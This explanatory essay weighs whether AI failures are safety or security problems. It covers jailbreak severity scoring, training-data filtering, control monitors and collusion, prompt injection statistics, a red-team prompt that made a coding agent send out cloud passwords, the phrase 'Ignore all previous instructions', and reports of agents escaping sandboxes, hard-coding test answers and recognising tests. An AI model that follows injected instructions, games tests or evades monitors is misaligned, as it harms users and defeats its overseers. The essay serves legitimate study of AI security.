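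Neither answer shows whether the same wording would also get Fable 5 to find the difficult vulnerabilities that only a model of its class can find, which is what the government most needed to know. The Amazon researchers used published and planted flaws. Weaker models also did well on these, so the comparison provides little evidence of what the wording could get Fable 5 to find in harder code. A better test would use the same wording on software with unpublished vulnerabilities that the weaker models miss.

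In response to the dispute, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

To see how the axes work, suppose a tester asks a model to translate an old program into a newer language and comment on each change. The comments reveal subtle memory errors that no other public model can find.

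- **Capability gain** is the uplift, measured against the tools attackers already have. The invented finding scores high because it would speed up even an expert. It would score lower if most of the reported errors were false alarms, since the attacker would need expertise to pick out the real ones.
- **Breadth of capability gain** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. This one works on many programs but reveals only one type of error, so it falls in the middle. A technique that worked on a single vulnerability would score zero.
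- **Ease of weaponization** depends on the effort and skill needed to get from the technique to a working attack. A single request produces the comments, but the attacker still has to write the exploit, so this score is also in the middle.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. Programmers ask for translations all the time and might stumble on it, so it scores high. It would score zero if finding it had taken months of specialist work and the tester had kept it confidential.

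The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the model has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and record the finding as CJS-0. If a free model found the same memory errors six months later, the hypothetical jailbreak would drop to CJS-0, even though the jailbroken model's behaviour had not changed. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it before then would have been severe, but today every scanner detects it.

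This is a sensible way to decide which reports need attention first. But it means low uplift can come close to overriding every other consideration, and Anthropic drafted it just after a dispute in which low uplift was Anthropic's main defence. Also, if every developer measures uplift against its competitors' latest releases, each new model may add little while the help available to attackers keeps growing.

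### Leaving the capability out

Filters and refusals leave the capability in the model and try to control access to it. A more radical remedy is to train a model that never acquires the capability. This is especially attractive for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't force a downloader to run a filter, and the downloader can fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) until it stops refusing.

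O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this remedy by removing text about dual-use biology from the training data. They first searched every document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents passed this quick check. In one version, the team then used a small classifier to select which flagged documents to remove. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training required. In a stricter version, they removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of those used in the main stage of training.

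The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested them with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model did not see the choices side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no apparent loss of performance on unrelated subjects.

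Next the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues make only modest claims for this figure of 10,000 steps, because anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the 24,453 papers and the accompanying tests had cost their makers over $200,000.

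The filtered models still answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the context, and an agent with a search tool could fetch such passages itself. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful subjects scramble its internal processing, reduced this problem. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

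More precise filtering appears to work better. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so the model could still learn from the rest of an article that mentioned a disease in one sentence. They could not afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging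 for developers of much larger models.

Developers can also try to remove particular knowledge from a finished model by further training, called unlearning, which costs far less than starting again with cleaner data. However, the knowledge tends to come back. Rathi and Radford cite a series of studies in which a few steps of fine-tuning restored it, and found filtering ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method. Even harmless fine-tuning can undo the removal. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. One explanation is that training a finished model mostly suppresses knowledge without erasing it. Researchers are still trying to solve the problem, as in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026).

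### What removal would cost defenders

These experiments removed knowledge of biology and medicine, and their success may not carry over to finding vulnerabilities. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Finding a vulnerability mostly means understanding what a program does and noticing where that differs from what its author intended. A model learns to do this from ordinary code, bug reports and programming lessons, and filtering them all out would make it bad at programming. The gap in the biology experiments would also matter here, because anyone who asks a model to examine code supplies the code in the context.

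This supports Moussouris's view that removal would harm defence. She argues from how defenders work and does not measure the loss, but her argument is persuasive for ordinary vulnerabilities. It is weaker for ransomware or sabotaging a water plant, where a developer might remove specialised knowledge that few defenders would need.

Removal also affects everyone who uses the model. In the medical experiment, a filtered model's answers to common health questions were a tenth as likely to be correct, and a worried parent would get the same bad answers as a poisoner. To limit this harm in models that stay on the developer's own computers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could keep dual-use knowledge out of the model and store it in a database that only trusted users can reach. The model's ability to use a passage in its context, which was a weakness under attack, would then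 let it answer those users' questions.

Anthropic's two products divide users in a similar way, with fewer restrictions for the partners who get Mythos 5. In both arrangements, a defender has to be someone the developer already trusts. That is manageable for a large bank, but harder for a volunteer who maintains free software and wants to check it for vulnerabilities.

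## Should a misbehaving model be treated as an adversary?

Both sides of the dispute over Fable 5 had in mind a human attacker who wanted to break into other people's software. When an agent leaves its sandbox to finish a task, there is no human attacker, so its operator has to decide whether to plan for an accident or to treat the model itself as the opponent.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early answer in an online post, where he claimed that security problems and "control" problems are basically the same set. Christiano used "control" to mean what researchers now call alignment, which is getting a model to aim at what people intend. Researchers now mostly use the word for limiting the damage a misaligned model could do. He liked the security label partly because it sounds less exotic, but he insisted that it was not misleading, since the technical problems would probably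 appear first as security problems.

*Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* quotes two reasons from a longer essay by Christiano, "Security and Alignment". The first is that an AI system that works in the real world needs code, hardware and rewards that stay stable while people try to tamper with them. The second is that if a serious failure could arise naturally in a very capable AI, an attacker will probably cause it first. Suppose an accounting assistant would approve a false invoice under some rare combination of circumstances. On Christiano's view, a fraudster will probably learn to produce that combination before it occurs by chance.

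Both reasons concern human attackers. A more ambitious argument puts the model, or the process that trains it, in the attacker's place:

1. A system is secure if it behaves well even on inputs chosen by a capable optimiser, meaning anything that searches many options for the one that best serves its goal.
2. A misaligned model is such an optimiser, and so is a training process that favours whatever scores highest.
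3. Developers therefore need the same assurance against their own models and training as against human attackers.

### Can anyone secure a system against a smarter opponent?

Judging a system by its worst input sets a higher standard than ordinary engineering does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, explains the difference in Arbital's *AI safety mindset* with a loose analogy from mathematical logic. A bridge engineer needs a design that stands up, while a security engineer needs one that survives every attack the opponent can think of. The added "every" makes success harder to achieve and to recognise, since a design that has survived a thousand attacks may fail against the next.

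The cryptographer Wei Dai told Christiano that he hoped AI would not have to meet this standard. Dai knew two ways to secure a computer system. One is to prove that no attack works, and the other is to find and fix the vulnerabilities before an attacker finds them. A proof would need a formal definition of what the attacker can do, which seemed very hard to write. People also can't expect to find every vulnerability that an even slightly smarter opponent could find.

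Christiano replied that he would be happy with a defence against opponents no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power, because a much stronger attacker could break a system's physical security anyway. He suggested using red teams, which play the attacker by taking a newly trained model and trying to construct a believable situation in which the model would fail disastrously. Developers add each such situation to the training and repeat the process until the team finds no more.

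Dai answered that a red team can find only some kinds of failure, and that a human judge has to recognise each one as a disaster. A cleverer system could fail in ways that neither would catch. Christiano acknowledged that he had no solution, only an approach he considered plausible. It would make bad inputs increasingly hard to find without eliminating them all, and it would not fix vulnerabilities that the learning process introduced.

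Dai's objection is strongest for the model itself. In 2025 Shah and colleagues judged that researchers were far from being able to certify, without checking every input, that a model gives only safe outputs. Proof is more promising for the software around a model, because programmers can prove properties of small conventional programs. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* notes that such a proof holds however intelligent the attacker is.

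A proof about a program covers only the property it states. Yudkowsky imagines a password checker with a proof that it only ever replies "Yep" or "Nope". The program compares the letters in order and stops at the first wrong one, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. An attacker can time the replies and recover the password letter by letter.

Yudkowsky thinks security against a superintelligence is unobtainable. He argues that the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to do harm, and that any containment should be a precaution in case the designers got that wrong. On this view, adversarial thinking is mainly useful for finding mistakes in a design before anyone builds it.

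### Does training search for flaws as an attacker does?

Yudkowsky's comparison applies even if the model isn't malicious. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing what it perceives would take up science and art, since both involve finding patterns. Yudkowsky points out that the AI could earn far more reward by building devices that encrypt endless strings of zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look like noise until the key was revealed, then compress to almost nothing. To foresee this, a designer has to search the options as hard as the AI would, much as a cryptographer does when trying to break a cipher.

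Even a process with no understanding can find such a flaw if it tries enough options. Suppose one in every million candidate programs gets a perfect score by exploiting a flaw in the test, and no other program scores as high. If a process draws a million candidates at random and keeps the one with the best score, it has about a 63% chance of keeping one that exploits the flaw (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000). Real training adjusts a model step by step instead of drawing at random, so it could find the flaw much sooner if partly exploiting it also raised the score.

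*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, argues that when one model helps to train or check another, the main model may learn to exploit the helper's faults. The essay adds that the "adversary" in practice might be only stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights.

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, thinks this takes the comparison with security too far. An attacker studies a defence and changes tactics, but the laws that govern training are not "thinking back". He agrees that a misaligned model would think back once it existed, making adversarial thinking appropriate. Until then, he sees the task as building a model that doesn't game its specifications. He believes researchers have made enormous progress on this, mostly by starting from large pre-trained models. In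 one experiment he cites, pre-training led the language model RoBERTa to rely less on shortcuts in its later training examples and more on general features of language.

A reader who debated this with Pope agreed that training has no intent to deceive. But training searches for a program that scores well, and developers choose the scoring rule and the examples. If most choices produce a misaligned model, developers may create an adversary through theirs, so they need to think adversarially when making them.

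The disagreement is therefore about how easily training goes wrong. The RoBERTa experiment is weak evidence for optimism because its tasks gave the model no tests to tamper with. Claude Opus 4, a far larger and later model, still sometimes hard-coded the answers to its tests. However, a plain instruction reduced this behaviour, which supports Pope's view that gaming a score does not by itself make a model an adversary.

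One comment on Yudkowsky's article distinguished two worries that are easy to conflate when a model is called an adversary. A system may pursue its developers' chosen goal so well that they regret choosing it, or it may pursue a different goal. The commenter found it reasonable to assume that a maximiser might maximise very well, but considered it "considerably more speculative" to assume that any impressive training run may produce a malicious superintelligence. The commenter also thought the article hadn't shown why this resembles a security problem. A reply cited evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures that want many other things. It added that a sufficiently advanced system with the wrong goal might pretend to have the right one.

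If that can happen, Pope's dividing line is correct but hard to use. Developers can't tell when training has produced a misaligned model, because a model that hides its aim might pass the same tests as an aligned one. They can concentrate on better training, as Pope recommends, but they also have to limit what the model can access before they know whether the limits are necessary.

In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Ben Pace explains why seeing more of what a model does may not be enough to make it secure. He gives the example of a prison where inmates do chores around the buildings. If staff start watching office block 17 and rewarding good work there, they get more useful work, but inmates who were planning a tunnel in block 17 can dig it in block 18. Similarly, researchers who learn to read part of a model's reasoning may correct that part and leave problems in a part they can't read.

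Pace also distrusts plans to repair faults as they appear. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said that one would have to be "rather incompetent" to build an AI without a way to add terms to its objective when it behaved badly. Pace replies that repairing faults afterwards is fine for an ordinary malfunction, but by the time a government discovers a flaw in its computer security, a powerful intruder may already be inside.

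The prison example assumes inmates who already want to escape. One commenter, replying to Pace, preferred to prevent such an opponent from arising. Developers might use a detector to catch hostile goals during training. Nothing is working against the detector at that stage, but if it misses a hostile goal by chance, the result could be a model that does work against it. So the detector needs a very low failure rate, but only "in the absence of adversarial optimization".

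### Are the two kinds of problem really the same?

A system can need extreme reliability even without an adversary. Yudkowsky notes that NASA would not accept a space probe whose software crashed when seven planets lined up, even though no one would be trying to line them up. A detector that misses one hostile goal in ten million would probably be good enough, unless a model could work out which goals the detector misses. Developers need to know whether a model could do this before they can say what assurance they need.

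Christiano's claim that attackers will find failures first also has an exception. One commenter on his post imagined a model that fails only when its input contains a certain password. Outside attackers can't trigger the failure without the password. If the password is twelve random lower-case letters, there are 26^12 possibilities, or about 95 million billion. A tester who tried a million a second would need about 3,000 years to go through them all.

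The commenter thought it would be hard for an attacker to plant such a password. Attackers can now do this by poisoning training data, as NIST's catalogue of attacks describes, so hidden triggers have become an ordinary security concern. That supports Christiano's claim about the kind of problem, but it doesn't help a tester find the trigger. The trigger might not even be a password, but evidence of real use that testers can't convincingly fake.

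Another commenter worried that the security view would distract from finding out in detail what people value. Security engineers tend to formulate a few general principles and stop there. Christiano replied that if a gap between an AI's values and people's values caused trouble, it would most likely be in a situation someone had crafted to exploit the gap. He also doubted that detailed knowledge of human values was critical, so long as AI systems worked well and people kept effective control of them.

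This reply explains how such a gap might be found but not how to fix it. The agent that cancelled a doctor's appointment to free time for work needed to know that its owner cared about the appointment. An attacker could exploit the agent's ignorance, but fixing it requires the agent to learn what its owner wants.

A drawback of the security view is that researchers who concentrate on exotic attacks have less time for basic problems. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article points out that many proposals for aligning AI have such problems, such as making systems a hundred times as expensive to run. The commenter guesses that early cryptographers were right to look first for ideas that might work at all, and would adopt the security mindset later, once there are workable approaches to attack.

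Security and alignment problems overlap heavily but are not identical. It makes sense to plan for the model being an adversary when deciding what it may access, because the plan will also limit the damage from accidents and outside attackers. Assuming hostility makes less sense when explaining a particular failure, since it could lead developers to look for a hidden aim when the fault lies in a badly chosen score.

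### The model as an untrusted insider

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks, combines both approaches. Shah and colleagues first try to train an aligned model. In case that fails, they add security measures like those companies use against untrusted employees, such as access control, logging and auditing. A monitor that uses little compute checks the model's outputs and passes suspicious cases to a more capable monitor that uses more.

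They don't plan for an adversary in every case. If an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance, they classify this as a mistake and leave it mostly to ordinary safety engineering. They also limit how capable an opponent they plan for, as Christiano does in his exchange with Dai. They prepare for abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, on the assumption that AI won't improve in sudden large jumps.

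Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, brought a similar idea to a business audience in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026). He sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and asks how a company should contain a model that it can't fully understand. He proposes treating advanced models as insider risks because, even without malice, any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence.

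Nadella wants the controls on what a model can access and do to sit outside the model. He traces this to a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or alter the mechanism that limits it. He says companies should "assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start", and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and the model can't alter. He accepts that models can test one another but warns that a company may end up with one opaque model monitoring another.

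When Nadella repeated the comparison in Sydney that November, Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, drew out its implications for authority. A bank doesn't let an analyst sign payments from its treasury account just because the analyst is brilliant. Someone else decides whether the analyst may sign, and keeps a register of who may do what. Neely complains that most companies that install AI settle both questions "with a single click".

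On September 14, 2026, Microsoft's AI division published its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft of rules for its models' conduct, to guide their development in 2027 and beyond. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the division, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The company linked the timing partly to recent hacking campaigns that used AI agents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026).

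Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that Microsoft's draft code of conduct bars its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. That rule would cover an agent that leaves its sandbox to fetch a file, whatever its motive.

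The code and Nadella's essay ask for some of the same behaviour but try to get it in different ways. If Microsoft trains a model to accept shutdown, the rule works only as well as the training. Nadella's emergency brake is supposed to work even if the training fails, so it boxes the model in a way the code does not. The same applies to visible reasoning, which Nadella calls non-negotiable but doesn't consider dependable, because nobody yet knows how to make what a model writes consistently faithful.

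### Where the insider comparison breaks down

Christiano has also defended a version of the comparison. Daniel Filan, host of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021), asked him how a misaligned AI could be much worse than a really bad employee. Christiano answered that the "bad employee metaphor is not that bad", though he thought some other alignment researchers might disagree.

One difference is motive. An employer who suspects an employee can look for debts or a grudge, and can rely on the fear of dismissal or prison as a deterrent. A model has no settled motive. The same weights can produce an assistant that is careful in one conversation and follows an attacker's instructions in another, after reading a page of hostile text. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, their main motive seemed to be learning how their test was scored, according to the evaluator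 METR. Looking for a grudge would not have predicted this. Nadella's version of the comparison largely avoids the problem because it is based on what the model can access.

Copying a model causes more trouble because the copies may make the same mistakes. Banks often require a second person to approve a large payment. If two reviewers each miss one bad payment in ten, and their errors are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. But if both reviewers are copies of the same model, a false invoice that fools one may fool the other, and together they could still miss one in ten. Nadella's rule that no model should verify its own work addresses part of this problem. But a different model may still miss some of the same errors, and Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned monitor might deliberately not report another model's bad actions. They therefore want any safety argument based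 on monitoring to hold even if the models collude.

In other respects, a model is easier to guard against than a person. Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to do more specialised tasks than human employees, so a company can give each one narrower permissions. Unlike an employer, developers can also replay the same situation thousands of times with small changes, and deliberately turn the model into an adversary to test their safeguards. In the tests that Shah and colleagues propose, a red team prompts or fine-tunes the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for real damage, and the developers measure how far it gets.

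Retraining also makes a model's record less useful for deciding how much access to give it. When a bank gives an employee more authority after years of honest work, it is still dealing with the same person. A developer can replace a model's weights overnight while the product keeps its name and passwords. Unless someone repeats the tests and reviews the permissions, the new version will have access granted on the basis of the old version's record.

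## What changes when a failure is called a vulnerability?

Calling a failure a vulnerability changes how much testing a new version of a model needs, what test it has to pass, and what people expect the developer to do when it fails. Safety engineers estimate how often the model will fail in normal use, so they can run it on a sample of ordinary tasks and count the failures. Security engineers ask whether someone who keeps trying will find a failure, and they can learn little about that from ordinary tasks.

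### One success in a thousand attempts

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark of prompt injection attacks from the company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker can learn from earlier failures, the success rate was around 5–6%.

If each of 100 attempts had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.999^100). The measured figure is lower, which seems odd at first, because an attacker who learns from failures should do better than one whose chance of success stays the same.

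Rounding could explain the whole gap. "Roughly 0.1%" might mean from 0.05% to 0.15%, and at those rates the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be between 4.9% and 13.9%.

Another explanation is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks never work on 92 of every 100 tasks and work 1.25% of the time on the other eight. A single attempt would still succeed 0.1% of the time on average, but 100 attempts at each task would succeed on only 5.7% of tasks, because most of the attempts would be on tasks where attacks never work. Differences between tasks lower the 100-attempt figure, and learning raises it. The published figures combine the two effects, so they can't show that adapting is useless.

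Anthropic's figures also can't show how often an attacker who makes more attempts would succeed. In the example with eight weak tasks, success levels off at 8% however many attempts the attacker makes. But if all tasks are equally weak and the true success rate per attempt is 0.055%, which also rounds to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is 5.4% after 100 attempts and 42% after 1,000. Both cases fit the figures, and a bank deciding whether to let the model read its mail would want to know which is closer to the truth.

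The 0.1% rate is per attack, and most ordinary documents contain no attack. Suppose an assistant reads a million documents. If one in 10,000 contained an attack like those in the benchmark, the million would contain 100 attacks, and we should expect 0.1 successes, or one for every ten million documents. If every document contained such an attack, we should expect about 1,000 successes.

A safety engineer might accept that rate for many uses. It is less reassuring for a company that an attacker has singled out, because the attacker can make all 100 attempts against that company. If the benchmark figures carried over to real companies, an attacker who made 100 attempts against each of 1,000 companies could expect to succeed at 50 or 60 of them.

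An average can also hide a single attack that nearly always works. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving the company's coding agent a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read a file of cloud passwords and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. This test differs from the benchmark because the instructions came from the agent's own user, but an attacker who finds such a prompt has no reason to use any other.

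Averages are more useful when nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure. Anthropic reports that an automatic check in the same coding agent catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than its user wanted, so about 170 of every 1,000 would go ahead. A company can plan around that number as it plans around staff errors, provided its own tasks resemble the ones Anthropic measured.

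Even that condition may fail if a model can recognise a test. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare this problem with malicious software that checks where it is running. Analysts often open a suspicious program inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. Some malware checks for signs of one, such as an unusually small hard drive, and does nothing harmful if it finds them. Similarly, a model might check for news websites or an internet connection. If it behaves well only when it detects a test, more of the same tests will make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

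### Are researchers looking for the right worst case?

Searching for the worst input takes effort that could go into more common failures. In *How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, the speaker complained that attacks found with advanced optimisation methods dominate too much of the research on jailbreaks. Optimisation suited older research on image classifiers, where an attacker needed a tiny change to a picture that would fool the program. People can write jailbreaks by hand, and the speaker thought researchers had mostly ignored those who do it over a long conversation. For example, someone might get a refusal, ask a milder question, and work back towards the original request over the next ten messages.

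The speaker also objected to how researchers count successful attacks. Developers have moved away from judgmental refusals, so a recent model may answer a sensitive question carefully where an older one would have declined. If a benchmark still counts only a refusal as correct, it will score the careful answer as a successful attack. For example, a model that tells a worried caller which two medicines are dangerous together could fail such a benchmark even though it did what its developer's policy requires.

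This complaint is consistent with the evidence that lenient judges make jailbreaks look more dangerous than they are. Spending months on worst-case testing still makes sense if a single successful jailbreak could help someone build a biological weapon. For a shop's customer service assistant, that time would probably be better spent testing what customers actually type. The speaker suggested that, for agents, sharing private data from the context is now a more pressing problem than repeating training data.

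### What would count as fixed?

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders told Anthropic about three flaws in its coding agent, Claude Code, that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review it, and the project's settings file contained a command. Claude Code read the settings at startup and ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the program wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs the project's settings.

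A programmer can check this repair by reading the code. If the program doesn't open the file until the user agrees, it makes no difference how cleverly the attacker wrote the file.

No equivalent line of code can be corrected to stop the prompt that stole the passwords. Anthropic could train the model on the prompt and some variations, but the same weights produce all of the model's other answers, so the training might also make it refuse genuine setup instructions. A reworded attack might still work. Anthropic writes that defences in the model "shape only what the agent tends to do". The only defence it considers reliable here is to block the outgoing message and keep the password file out of reach, both from outside the model.

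Williams-King and colleagues argue that developers mostly patch the particular attack they have seen. Their best example is the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions", which users could use to bypass the operator's instructions on OpenAI's leading models from September 2022 to July 2024. A model trained to resist a request in one form may still comply with it in another, such as base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

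Prompt injection has been compared to memory corruption, one of the oldest problems in software security. In the programming language C, a program can reserve 100 slots in memory, numbered 0 to 99, and then write to slot 100. The computer doesn't prevent this, and overwrites whatever is stored there. Since computers keep instructions and data in the same memory, an attacker can often use such an error to take control of the machine. Despite decades of defences, memory errors still account for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. The lasting solutions are to prove the code correct, which is very laborious, or to use a language such as Rust or Python that normally prevents these errors.

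Williams-King and colleagues conclude that developers should design models for security from the beginning. The comparison is persuasive for prompt injection, because a model's context also mixes commands with data, but less so for jailbreaks. A programming language can prevent programs from writing past the end of an array because "past the end" has an exact meaning. Nobody has defined "helps someone build a weapon" that exactly, so a better design wouldn't be enough unless someone also made the definition more precise.

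Their figures for NASA show how much definitions matter even in ordinary software. Professional code typically has 15 to 50 bugs in every 1,000 lines, or 6,000 to 20,000 in a program of 400,000 lines. NASA spends about $30 million a year on one application of that length and gets the rate down to 0.01, or four bugs in total. A bug is a departure from a program's intended behaviour, so an engineer can't count bugs without a detailed statement of what the program is supposed to do.

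Without such a statement, a developer who says that a jailbreak is "fixed" may mean only that the reported prompt no longer works. A more careful developer would also test variations. Suppose testers try 3,000 rewordings and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 0.1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.999^3,000), so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But this holds only for rewordings like those tested, and an attacker can try something else. The next round of training could also bring the failure back, so the developer would have to repeat the test for every new version.

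Programmers who fix a crash can usually find the faulty instruction and explain why the new one is right, whereas developers who respond to a jailbreak can usually show only that the model now behaves differently on the examples they tried. This is a difference of degree, because most commercial software has no complete specification either, and its patches sometimes fail.

### Who pays for a jailbreak?

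A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report security faults. Google opened one for its AI products in October 2025. It had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports under earlier programmes, according to *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025).

Google's AI bug bounty pays when an attack does something to a victim, such as changing an account or stealing data, but not when an attacker only gets the model to write something. Welle's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty Program with Rewards Up to $30,000* gives examples that qualify, including a prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google defines four kinds of prompt attack and excludes only one from the bounty, the kind that produces forbidden content. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New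 AI Bug Bounty Program* lists jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues as out of scope, which is too broad for prompt injection.

Google said it didn't believe a bounty was the right format for content problems. It asks people to report them through a feedback feature in the product, which records details such as the model version. Kotsovinos and Flynn say the safety teams need these details to diagnose the model's behaviour and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". Google therefore treats a jailbreak as a training problem rather than a fault it can patch.

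Before the AI programme took over, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that anyone could find online.

When OpenAI opened a bug bounty in 2023, it excluded the content of its models' answers for a similar reason, saying that such problems are not separate bugs it can fix directly. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI used its bounty form for vulnerabilities and a different form for reports of harmful content. They also classify Anthropic's form on the bounty platform HackerOne as a vulnerability form.

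Anthropic has nevertheless paid for jailbreaks through a separate programme. In August 2024 it expanded this programme to reward universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many forbidden subjects. A developer can run such a programme if it states the target precisely, for example by offering a reward for one technique that gets a model to answer every question on a fixed list. The developer still has no line of code to patch, but it learns how strong its safeguards are and gets examples for training.

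An open-ended offer for jailbreaks would be much harder to run, since any rewording could become a new claim. Reports that are easy to produce can also overwhelm reviewers. Google stopped accepting reports about product vulnerabilities in its separate bounty for open-source software after this happened with invalid AI-generated submissions, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.

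Narrow bounties leave some people who have a serious finding with no obvious place to report it. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one to use, and many jailbreaks ended up on social media. Depending on the form, people filing reports were asked for between seven and 53 pieces of information. There was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same jailbreak might also work on the competitors' models.

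### Reporting a flaw without settling what it is

Longpre and colleagues published a proposal in 2025 that would accept every kind of report and sort them afterwards. They call what people report a "flaw", which covers any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An invented legal citation, a jailbreak and a leaked file would all count.

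Under one pair of definitions, a hazard and a vulnerability are both a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference is that safety engineers commonly use the word "hazard" and security professionals use "vulnerability".

Their reporting system, FLARE-AI, starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

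The answers to the first two questions determine which questions come next. If a lawyer reports an invented citation that has reached a court, the form includes questions about the harm and can skip those about attackers. If the answer to the third question is yes, the form directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Only six fields are compulsory. The system then produces a report in a standard format that the person can send to several developers and public databases at once.

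This seems a sensible way to avoid arguing over labels before anyone has looked at the problem. But it only postpones the argument, because the developer who receives the report still has to decide whether anything is wrong. The word "implicit" makes that harder, since the developer and the person reporting may disagree about what the policy was. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that defining a reportable flaw requires value judgments about acceptable behaviour. They haven't yet measured whether their system leads to more reports or faster repairs. Accepting a wider range of reports would also give companies more to read, which was Google's difficulty with its open-source bounty.

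### When governments change the label

Labels also affect which failures public bodies look for. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name includes neither "safety" nor "security", but the department told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

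Critics objected that social harms were no longer covered. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, was concerned that the British government had explicitly removed bias from the scope of its own AI institute. Suppose a council uses a model to rank applications for housing, and the model ranks disabled applicants lower. There is no attacker, so testers who begin with a threat model have no reason to look for this, and the applicants may not know that it happened.

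A small institute might still do better work by concentrating on a few severe dangers, and other regulators could test for discrimination. The criticism is weaker if those regulators do so and get the same access to unreleased models as the institute.

### California's suit against OpenAI

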